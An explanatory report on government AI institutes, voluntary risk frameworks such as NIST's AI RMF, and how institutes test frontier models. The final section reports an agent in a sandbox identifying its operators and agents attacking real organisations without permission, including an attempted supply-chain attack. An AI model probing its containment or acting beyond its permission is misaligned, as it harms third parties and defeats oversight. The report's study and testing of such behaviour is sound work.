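# National AI standards institutes: their part in voluntary frameworks and the effects of staffing cuts

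## What the institutes are and what makes a framework voluntary

National AI institutes are small technical bodies inside governments that test AI models, work out how to measure what the models can do, and write guidance for the companies that build and use them. The two best known are the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. None of these bodies can approve a model or keep one off the market. Developers give them access by agreement, and companies follow their guidance by choice or because someone other than the institute requires it. Governments founded most of the institutes between late 2023 and early 2025. Since then the American ones have lost staff, money and leaders,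 and people disagree about how much that matters when the institutes cannot require anyone to use their work.

### Four kinds of body

A large AI company may deal with a measurement agency, a security institute, a standards committee and a regulator in the same month. All four publish documents about AI risk, which are easy to confuse. The documents differ in who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

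NIST is a measurement institute. Congress set it up in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its traditional work is physical measurement, which includes calibrating instruments, supplying reference materials of known composition and keeping official time. When Arvind Raman took office as director in June 2026, NIST described itself as one of the country's longest-running physical science laboratories and listed AI among the fields in which it does research and helps to develop standards. Laboratories use NIST's methods because they trust them and because other laboratories use them too. This arrangement is harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed unit for the trustworthiness of a model, so much of the work is deciding what to measure. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does most of this work. It also produces the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide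 to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, first published in January 2023.

An AI safety or security institute, such as UK AISI or CAISI, has a narrower job. Its staff test the most capable models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and try to do so before public release. Testing before release requires the developer's consent. According to a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), CAISI's memoranda of understanding with leading developers give it privileged access to models before and after release, a confidential channel for sharing results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that staff may try to break the models' safeguards. Consent matters less for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. CAISI needs no such agreement to assess these models, and it has assessed several from China.

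The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are consensus standards bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), not NIST. Committees of experts, most of them from industry, draft the standards, and the national members vote on them. NIST can publish guidance on its own authority after a round of public comment, while an ISO committee has to wait until enough of its members agree. This takes longer but usually gives the result wider acceptance abroad. NIST also contributes to consensus standards through a pilot project in which its staff write a first text, called a "zero draft", and hand it to a standards body to debate. The first two outlines cover the testing of AI systems and the documentation of datasets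 and models. CAISI helps industry develop consensus standards but does not issue them.

A regulator can compel developers to comply with its rules. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can serve many different uses. Through the office, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

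The consequences of refusing to cooperate distinguish these bodies better than their daily work does, since the AI Office and UK AISI may run rather similar tests on a model. If a company ignores NIST's guidance, NIST does nothing. If it turns UK AISI away, UK AISI does not test its unreleased model. If it disregards an ISO standard, it cannot truthfully claim to conform to it. If it refuses to cooperate with the AI Office, it may be fined.

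### What "voluntary" means

A voluntary framework is published guidance, or a set of commitments, that no law obliges an organisation to follow. The body that wrote it does not carry out inspections or issue fines. A recent example is NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The ninth practice is to notify the government of incidents. The agencies present all ten as voluntary, so a developer that does not report an incident breaks none of their rules, although another law may still require it to report.

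Voluntary guidance can still be precise. The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. It adds that "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting hidden instructions in material the agent reads. Such precise definitions make a document useful to people who didn't write it, and those people can make its advice mandatory.

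Contracts are the most direct way to make a voluntary framework binding. A customer can require a supplier to follow a named framework, and any departure from it is then a breach of contract that a court can remedy. The institute that wrote the framework has no part in this. Procurement rules do the same on a larger scale. A government that buys software can make the framework a condition of sale, though a supplier can still refuse and lose the business.

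Legislatures can go further and cite a framework in a statute, either requiring companies to follow it or rewarding those that do, for example with a defence against liability. A statute that cites a fixed edition becomes outdated as the framework is revised. If the statute cites the latest version instead, agency staff change the legal standard each time they revise their guidance, even though the agency has no power to make rules.

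Insurers can ask applicants whether they follow a framework and use the answer to set the premium or refuse cover. In a negligence case, the judge or jury has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a respected public framework is evidence of that, though seldom conclusive. If a company falsely advertises that it follows a framework, that may also count as deception.

Some companies adopt voluntary frameworks without any pressure. One interviewee told Cybersecurity Dive that many firms base software design decisions on NIST documents such as the AI RMF, and would have to spend more on their own security testing if those documents lapsed. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the American situation, where there is little binding law to consult instead. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported in October 2026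 that Congress had passed no law broadly regulating the development or use of AI, and that only some states had acted. Without a national statute, a voluntary document may be the only national text on a question, and it then carries more weight than the body that issued it claimed.

### How the institutes came about

The security institutes date from the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST a long list of tasks. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, and the British and American governments each used the summit to announce an AI Safety Institute. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had created earlier that year inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed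 Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that NIST created the American institute in response to the executive order.

The British institute began as something like a start-up within a ministry, while the American one began as a new office in NIST, an agency more than a century old. NIST filled the American institute's senior posts over the following months. According to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, those appointed in April 2024 included Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety and had earlier run OpenAI's team on aligning language models with human intentions. By then NIST had also formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and non-profits to contribute to the work, and the American and British institutes had agreed to work together.

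Other governments followed. Japan put its institute in an existing public agency for information technology in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that May. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024 (the Canadian institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US centre). India and France announced theirs in January 2025 to coordinate existing institutions, and Australia announced one in November 2025. An "institute" may thus be a staffed laboratory or little more than a coordinating office. The institutes' publications overlap with NIST's work. Japan AISI, for example, has written its own guidance on AI incidents because, in its view, existing frameworks, including NIST's guide to incident response, do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe.

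The table gives the main bodies, with NIST and the EU AI Office for comparison.

| Body | Parent | Founded | Main tasks | Legal powers over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (US) | Department of Commerce | 1901 | Measurement science, the AI RMF, support for standards bodies | None |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | November 2023 | Tests for national-security risks, assessment of foreign models, guidelines | None; tests unreleased models by agreement |
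| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | Tests of advanced models, research on safety and security, advice to government | None; tests unreleased models by agreement |
| Japan AISI | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with several ministries | February 2024 | Evaluation methods, guidance | None |
| Singapore AISI | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | Research on testing and safe design | None |
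| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI | None |
| Korea AISI | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT | November 2024 | Evaluation, technical and policy research | None |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | January 2025 (announced) | Research through partner institutions | None |
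| INESIA (France) | Office of the Prime Minister and the economy ministry | January 2025 | Coordination of existing public laboratories | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Early 2024 | Supervision of general-purpose models under the AI Act | Demands for information, evaluations, restrictions, fines |

### Changes of name and mission

The British institute changed its name first, in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security". He said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which it runs with the Home Office. It dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, which had originally included harms to society. It went on testing advanced models as before.

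Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made a larger change on 3 June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. President Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order within hours of taking office that January. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for CAISI. Several continue the institute's earlier work on guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations, which now focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to assess adversaries' AI systems for hidden flaws and foreign influence, track international competition in AI, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The list does not mention safety as an aim or the marking of AI-generated content, which had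 been one of the institute's tasks under Biden.

Observers disagreed about how much this changed the institute. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less the same. Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, saw a real departure in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, because the old institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society, while CAISI is to serve as "industry's primary point of contact". The two readings are compatible, since FedScoop was comparing the staff's tasks and Oduro was comparing whom the work would serve. Her account also shows that some of the narrowing came earlier. The plan at NIST's founding workshop in November 2023 included a working group on society and technology, which became a group on safety and security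 under the Biden administration.

NIST's AI Safety Consortium kept its name until May 2026, when it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it has about 280 members and six task groups, one of which still works on risks and impacts. The international network of institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name.

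The American institute's third name has the least to do with its mission. In late September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", except in statutory documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new term is easy to misread because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the order defines SI as the technologies that already fall under the statutory definition of AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes that definition, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the shift as a linguistic one. By 30 September NIST's long-standing overview of its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the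 new title but linked to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old one.

The centre's tasks have barely changed. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, matches the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the centre now works with "NIST staff" on standards, where the earlier text named the Information Technology Laboratory. That edit is not enough to show a reorganisation, and it may predate the new name. The centre's work could still change in substance depending on how "super intelligence" is defined. In his order, Trump also asks his science adviser for draft legislation defining the term in federal law, including whether it should cover more than "artificial intelligence" does now.

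### Whether the centre still belongs to NIST

CAISI appears to have remained part of NIST. Lutnick's statement of June 2025 said that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST, and Burkhardt (2025), the agency's acting director, repeated this a week later in *NIST Announcements*. When CAISI's director resigned in July 2026, Raman took over as acting head while running NIST, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. However, in November 2026 Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which, read literally, would mean the centre had left NIST.

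The October 2026 guidance on incidents identifies the centre as part of NIST, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* still described it that way in early November. Associated Press mentions that the head of the centre's "parent institute" is also its acting director, which makes sense only if the parent is NIST. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the looser phrase "Commerce Department unit", which fits anything inside NIST. "Independent" was most likely a loose choice of word in a story about pressure on the centre's independence. The same story reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that can change who directs the work without changing which agency the centre belongs to.

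## How a voluntary AI framework is written, revised and taken up

The AI RMF, NIST's general guide to AI risk, is free and about forty pages long. NIST spent two years developing it and published a record of each step. That record makes it the best case for studying how a voluntary framework is written, how much it helps companies, and how legislators and regulators turn it into something closer to a rule.

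### From a mandate to a published text

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress directed NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy [AI] systems", as the law firm Wiley recounts in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress had therefore settled the subject and the voluntary status before NIST began writing. NIST staff had to deliver a text whether or not companies wanted one. An industry committee, by contrast, usually takes up a project when enough of its members want a standard and will send people to write it, and the project can end if they lose interest.

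On 29 July 2021 NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. It gave the public three weeks to reply, then extended the deadline to 15 September. Staff summarised the replies for a first workshop in October. NIST began with questions that anyone could answer, including people without the money or time to sit on a committee. A committee tends to start from one member's draft, which gives that member an early advantage in deciding what is debated.

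In December 2021 NIST staff turned the replies and the workshop discussion into a concept paper, which NIST also opened to comment. NIST released the first full draft in March 2022 and held a second workshop at the end of that month. Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022) lists some of the questions NIST asked readers of this draft, including whether it covered AI risks "with the right specificity for various use cases". A second draft came out in August, and Biometric Update's *NIST listening to AI community on a proposed risk management framework* described the aim as a document that people in the field would accept as realistic but still aspirational. The third workshop took place in October.

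Between drafts, NIST staff read the comments, decided which to accept and rewrote the text. In a committee, an editor does this work and has to satisfy the members, and a determined member can delay the vote. Nobody outside NIST had a vote on the AI RMF, so staff could overrule an objection from a large company as easily as one from a private citizen. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) calls the process "consensus-driven", which is true only in the loose sense that staff looked for wording most people could accept. NIST also publishes the comments it receives, so outsiders can compare them with successive drafts and see whose requests NIST accepted. ISO committees generally keep their working papers private.

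NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, with a roadmap for further work, crosswalks to other frameworks and an early version of the AI RMF Playbook. The Playbook is an online companion that suggests practical steps for each part of the framework. NIST finished the first complete version of the Playbook two months later and planned to review readers' comments on it twice a year. Standards bodies mostly sell their documents and revisit them every few years. Few of their member companies would pay for frequent updates to a free document, and NIST does this work with salaried staff.

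The last step is to write what NIST calls profiles, which apply the framework to a particular setting or kind of system based on the user's requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST writes some profiles, and a company can write its own.

### The four functions and the Generative AI Profile

The core of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) consists of four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as having a way to inventory AI systems.

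- Govern covers the organisation as a whole: its policies, its training, who answers for what, and how it deals with suppliers.
- Map establishes the context of one system, including its purpose, its users, the people it may affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers the choice of tests and metrics for the risks found under Map, and tracking them over time.
- Manage is where the organisation decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them, and prepares for incidents.

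Most users would start with Govern and then move to Map, but NIST allows almost any order and expects users to repeat the process. An organisation may also use only some of the subcategories, and NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

The functions rely on definitions of risk and trustworthiness. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad (or good) its consequences would be. A trustworthy system has seven characteristics: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. These characteristics can conflict. For example, NIST notes that techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse.

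The Generative AI Profile applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It began with Biden's executive order of October 2023. NIST (2024) invited comments on a draft until 2 June 2024 and published the final version on 26 July, a much faster schedule than the framework's. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including "confabulation" (false statements that a model presents with confidence), leaks of personal data, weaker information security, and people trusting a system too much. It suggests actions against each risk and links them to subcategories of the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) puts the number of actions at over 400. NIST had used that figure for the draft, but gave just over 200 when it announced the final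 version. If both of NIST's counts are right, staff cut about half the actions after the comment period.

### A refund agent under the four functions

Suppose an online retailer builds a customer-service agent on a language model rented from an outside developer. The agent chats with customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds without anyone's approval. The figures in this example are invented.

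Under Govern, the retailer adds the agent to its inventory of AI systems, finds out which consumer and payment laws apply, trains the staff who will supervise it, and makes its executives responsible for the decision to use it. It also plans for what to do if the developer's model fails or changes. A manager could assign these clear tasks within a week. The retailer must then set its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will bear to achieve its aims, but NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". If no law or industry rule settles the matter, the company has to define a reasonable tolerance itself, for example by deciding whether the agent may pay out $50 or $5,000 without approval.

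Map is the most useful part for this company. Without it, the retailer would worry mainly about paying refunds it does not owe. Under Map it also has to consider harm to others, such as customers whom the agent wrongly turns away and whose losses never appear in the retailer's accounts. Staff write down what the agent is for, what information it lacks, how a person can step in, and what damage errors would do. They might list five dangers: the agent states a refund policy that does not exist, a customer talks it into paying a false claim, it refuses a valid one, it does worse with people who write poor English, or it reveals somebody else's order. At the end, the company makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.

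The Generative AI Profile helps only partly with this list. Most of its twelve risks concern what a model produces, such as false, hateful or infringing content. Paying a refund is an action with a direct cost, and the danger depends as much on the permissions the retailer gives the agent as on the words the model generates. The retailer has to work out the risks of such actions for itself.

The widest gap is in the Measure function. NIST tells users to start with the most significant risks, test in conditions like those of actual use, involve people who did not build the system, and record any risk they cannot measure. The retailer could take 1,000 past requests, have experienced staff decide each one, and count how often the agent wrongly pays or wrongly refuses. If the agent wrongly pays 2% of 10,000 requests a month, at an average of $40 each, the errors cost $8,000 a month. That may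 look small beside the wages saved, but the error rate will rise if the errors come from a trick that customers can share online.

The framework does not specify which of these measurements matter, how many tests are enough, or what result counts as a pass. If the agent pays none of 300 fraudulent test claims, the true rate could still be close to 1% by the usual statistical rule, and real fraudsters may be more inventive than the testers. NIST wrote in 2023 that experts did not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. It has since issued separate documents on the statistics of evaluation and, in August 2026, a draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method that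 organisations can use to build assessments around their own objectives. A retailer could use it to design a better test of the agent but would still have to choose its own pass mark.

Under Manage, the retailer ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each one. It might cap automatic refunds at $50, send larger ones to a person, let customers appeal, and give a supervisor a switch to turn the agent off. It also writes an incident plan and monitors the agent after launch. When the developer updates the model, the retailer should repeat the tests, since the old results are for a different system. These tasks are sound, but the framework again doesn't specify the numbers or details, such as how many bad refunds in an hour should trigger the switch or which records the company must keep to reconstruct later what the agent did.

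By the end, the retailer has put named people in charge and has a list of dangers that is probably longer than when it started, some test results, and a record of its reasons. A competitor could follow the same framework, set its cap at $2,000 instead of $50, and have an equal claim to be using it properly.

### How the text gains legal force

Several states have attached legal consequences to the framework. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that breaks the act can escape liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes the AI RMF into account.

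Colorado's AI Act, as the governor signed it in May 2024, uses the framework in two ways. A company that uses AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs or loans, must have a reasonable risk management policy, and the latest AI RMF is one of the standards for judging whether the policy is reasonable. A company that finds and corrects a violation also has a defence if it follows the framework. The legislature later postponed the act, so the 2024 text shows how lawmakers use the AI RMF more than what companies in Colorado have had to do.

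All three laws accept other recognised frameworks in place of NIST's, so a company that dislikes what NIST publishes can use another, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It is also hard for courts to decide when somebody "substantially complies" with a text that lets users choose which parts to apply. The refund agent would probably fall outside the main duties in Colorado's act, which was not written for decisions like shop refunds.

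Governments can also encourage use of the framework through their purchasing. In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered that the state's guidelines on buying generative AI build on the AI RMF. NIST also reports an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's main purchasing agency, evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. That agreement brings NIST's testing into procurement but does not by itself make the AI RMF a condition of sale. Private contracts that name the framework are harder to study because companies rarely publish them.

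Banking shows how a sector can make general guidance more demanding. In February 2026 the US Treasury released a risk management framework that adapts the AI RMF for financial institutions, according to Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has gone into more detail. OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including in customer service. It covers permitted uses, human control, outside vendors, testing and independent challenge, and it includes a method for sorting agents into tiers of risk. These subjects overlap with NIST's, though that does not prove the OCC borrowed from NIST. A supervisor adds review by someone with authority. If the retailer in the example were a bank, an examiner could ask to see its answers.

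Lawyers also expect voluntary texts to matter in court. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) suggests that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This forecast comes from a firm that sells advice on such matters, and the profile was still a preliminary draft at the time.

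There are no good figures on how many organisations use the AI RMF. Nobody has to register with NIST or report to it, so no official count exists. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* points readers to examples of organisations that use it, but these show only that some do. A survey would have to define "use" carefully, because a company that has adopted five subcategories and one that has adopted all 72 could both truthfully answer yes. Until someone conducts such a survey, the state laws are firmer evidence of the framework's influence than any claim about how widely it is used.

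### Revisions and new work since 2025

The Trump administration ordered the first revision of the AI RMF in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST staff had asked the public in 2021 what the framework should include, but the administration specified these removals in advance. NIST had planned a formal review with outside participation by 2028. In March 2026 it still listed the revised framework among its future tasks, and by June it described version 1.0 on its website as being revised.

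The affected wording includes one of the six categories under Govern, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and a subcategory of Map that recommends a demographically diverse team. Misinformation and the environment feature more in the Generative AI Profile, where two of the twelve risks concern information integrity and environmental impacts. For the refund agent, the change would matter most if NIST also weakened its advice on testing for bias, which the plan did not explicitly order. The retailer would still be subject to laws against discrimination, but it would have one less prompt to check whether the agent refuses some groups more often than others. Because the Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, a revision would change the terms of the legal defence without a vote in Texas.

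Most of NIST's other recent work responds to gaps like those in the refund example. In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support standards and research for AI agents. NIST says it wants people to be able to adopt agents with confidence, and wants agents to act securely on their users' behalf and work with one another. A related request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions. Its topics included how to limit and monitor an agent's access to the systems around it, a problem the retailer faces when it connects a language model to its payment system. CAISI also held a workshop to classify the ways agents use tools, and in March it listed guidelines on agent security as forthcoming. By then the initiative had collected many expert opinions but had not given companies a method to follow.

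NIST AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, is at a similar stage. NIST staff drew on workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review to describe current practices and unsolved problems. A company can use the report to check whether it has overlooked a kind of monitoring and to learn which difficulties others share. The report is less useful for deciding when to switch an agent off.

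On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water services. The profile is meant to point operators towards specific practices. A concept note comes early in the process. The original framework took just over thirteen months to go from concept paper to publication, and at that pace the profile would appear in about May 2027. NIST can move faster when the White House sets a deadline, as it did for the Generative AI Profile.

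NIST still normally puts its smaller documents out for public comment. It took comments until mid-September 2026 on draft templates for documenting AI systems, which it intends to pass to a standards body. On 24 November it opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it.

NIST can also work more quickly through workshops and invited groups. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the workshop in November. By then, NIST and two security agencies had already issued voluntary practices for incidents in training. Members of one group in the NIST consortium had given feedback on those practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident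 Response Practices*.

### The consortium

Outside organisations contribute through a standing body, the NIST AI Consortium. NIST renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026 and shifted its emphasis towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. One of its six task groups drafts a text for standards bodies on testing. Others work on evaluation methods, documentation templates, tools for assessing risks and impacts, and the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis. The sixth, on chemical and biological security, restarts an earlier group. FedScoop presented the new scope as part of a longer movement away from safety and traced it to the AI Action Plan, which had described the consortium's purpose as promoting AI development.

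By autumn NIST had added Task Group 8, which covers what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. MeriTalk reported that the group would bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. This was the group whose members commented on the incident practices.

Anyone can answer a public request for comment, but NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains that only organisations can join the consortium. Foreign organisations may apply. NIST screens applicants, and each member signs a cooperative research agreement naming every person who will take part. The agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph, and NIST staff must clear any outside article a member wants to publish about the work. NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August 2026, more than two years after the original consortium started.

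### Is the framework too general, and too close to industry?

Critics complain that nobody can test compliance with the AI RMF, and the refund example supports them. An auditor could check whether the retailer has an inventory, a responsible executive and a written risk tolerance, but could not fail it for setting the tolerance too high. A careless company can therefore produce the right paperwork and cite a respected public document in its defence. The state laws make this more serious because they give legal benefits to companies that follow the framework, even though it sets no threshold for compliance.

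NIST designed the framework to be general. It describes version 1.0 as voluntary, not specific to any sector and independent of particular uses, so that a hospital, a bank and a small software firm can all apply it. A refund limit that suits a shop would be no use to a hospital. Defenders add that detail belongs in profiles, the Playbook and sector regulators' rules, and the Treasury's version for finance suggests that this arrangement can work. It works less well where no regulator or profile covers the use, as is the case for most companies with a customer-service agent.

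Evidence of whether the AI RMF works would help settle the argument. Its generality would matter less if companies that used it had fewer or less serious failures than similar companies that did not. In 2023 NIST promised to develop ways to measure the framework's effect and encouraged users to evaluate it themselves. A good study would be difficult because companies that adopt voluntary guidance are likely to be more careful already.

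The other complaint is that the firms NIST guides have too much say in what it writes. An open comment period favours organisations that can pay people to write comments, and developers know things about their own systems that NIST cannot easily learn elsewhere. Some of the organisations that gave feedback on the incident practices were of the kind that would have to follow them. Oduro of Data & Society similarly objected to CAISI's role as industry's main point of contact.

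NIST can reply that it invites everyone, publishes the comments and leaves the final decision to its own staff. The consortium has included universities, unions and non-profits as well as companies. The lack of fixed limits in the AI RMF is weak evidence of industry influence, because Congress had asked for a voluntary framework and NIST has no power to impose limits. Anyone who suspects that companies shaped a particular passage can look for it in the published comments. The complaint about industry influence is stronger for guidance that NIST develops in the consortium, because members may not speak freely about its work and outsiders can't check it in the same way.

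## How the institutes test AI models and measure the results

CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests on models, so their staff have to decide what the AI RMF doesn't specify: which dangers to look for, how many attempts to give a model, how much computing power to allow for each attempt and what counts as success. These choices can change a result considerably, so readers need to know them to understand what a score means.

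### Agreement and access

A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release, begins with a legal agreement between the institute and the developer. The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in a notice that the Commerce Department later removed from its website. UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on the same day and had signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

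A memorandum of understanding usually records what each side intends to do and gives neither side much to enforce in court. It is useful because it settles in advance who may see the model, how the developer will supply it and what the institute may do with the results. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

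Developers often give CAISI a model with reduced safeguards or none, because a model's refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether it could have written one. The two kinds of safeguard are the model's own refusals, which it learns in training, and separate filters that the developer may add to block dangerous questions or answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Staff tested these three comparison models with the filters off but the trained refusals in place, so their scores could be somewhat below what they can do.

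CAISI used the American models through cloud services, without holding their files. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on servers it rented.

The developer decides how much access to give. When NIST announced the new agreements, it mentioned no right for CAISI to see a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data or every version under development. A developer could also keep a safeguard switched on, leave little time for testing before the launch, or not offer the model at all. The choice of version matters because developers keep training a model after first sharing it. UK AISI received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview after publishing its first results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported stronger results for that checkpoint and warned that estimates can change without a new release.

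### Tasks and elicitation

Once an institute has access to a model, its staff choose a danger within its remit to test for, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. UK AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

The staff then need tasks similar enough to the dangerous activity that success indicates a real risk. The simplest are written questions. CAISI uses a private set of sensitive biology questions to measure how often a model answers and in how much detail. It does not grade the answers for accuracy, so a model that gives confident but wrong answers could look as dangerous as one that answers correctly. The institute would need biologists to read the answers to tell the two apart.

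Cyber tasks are easier to grade. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, the model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a harder test, ExploitBench, which gives the model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. The hardest tasks use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. UK AISI's range The Last Ones represents a company's network, and the model has to get from first reconnaissance to a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps in nine milestones, including stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and taking programs apart to see how they work.

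Engineers also have to contain the model during a test. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the human operators. In a more serious failure later, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute traced this to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack, one that reaches victims through software they rely on. By October the institute had tightened some of its security and was still working on the rest.

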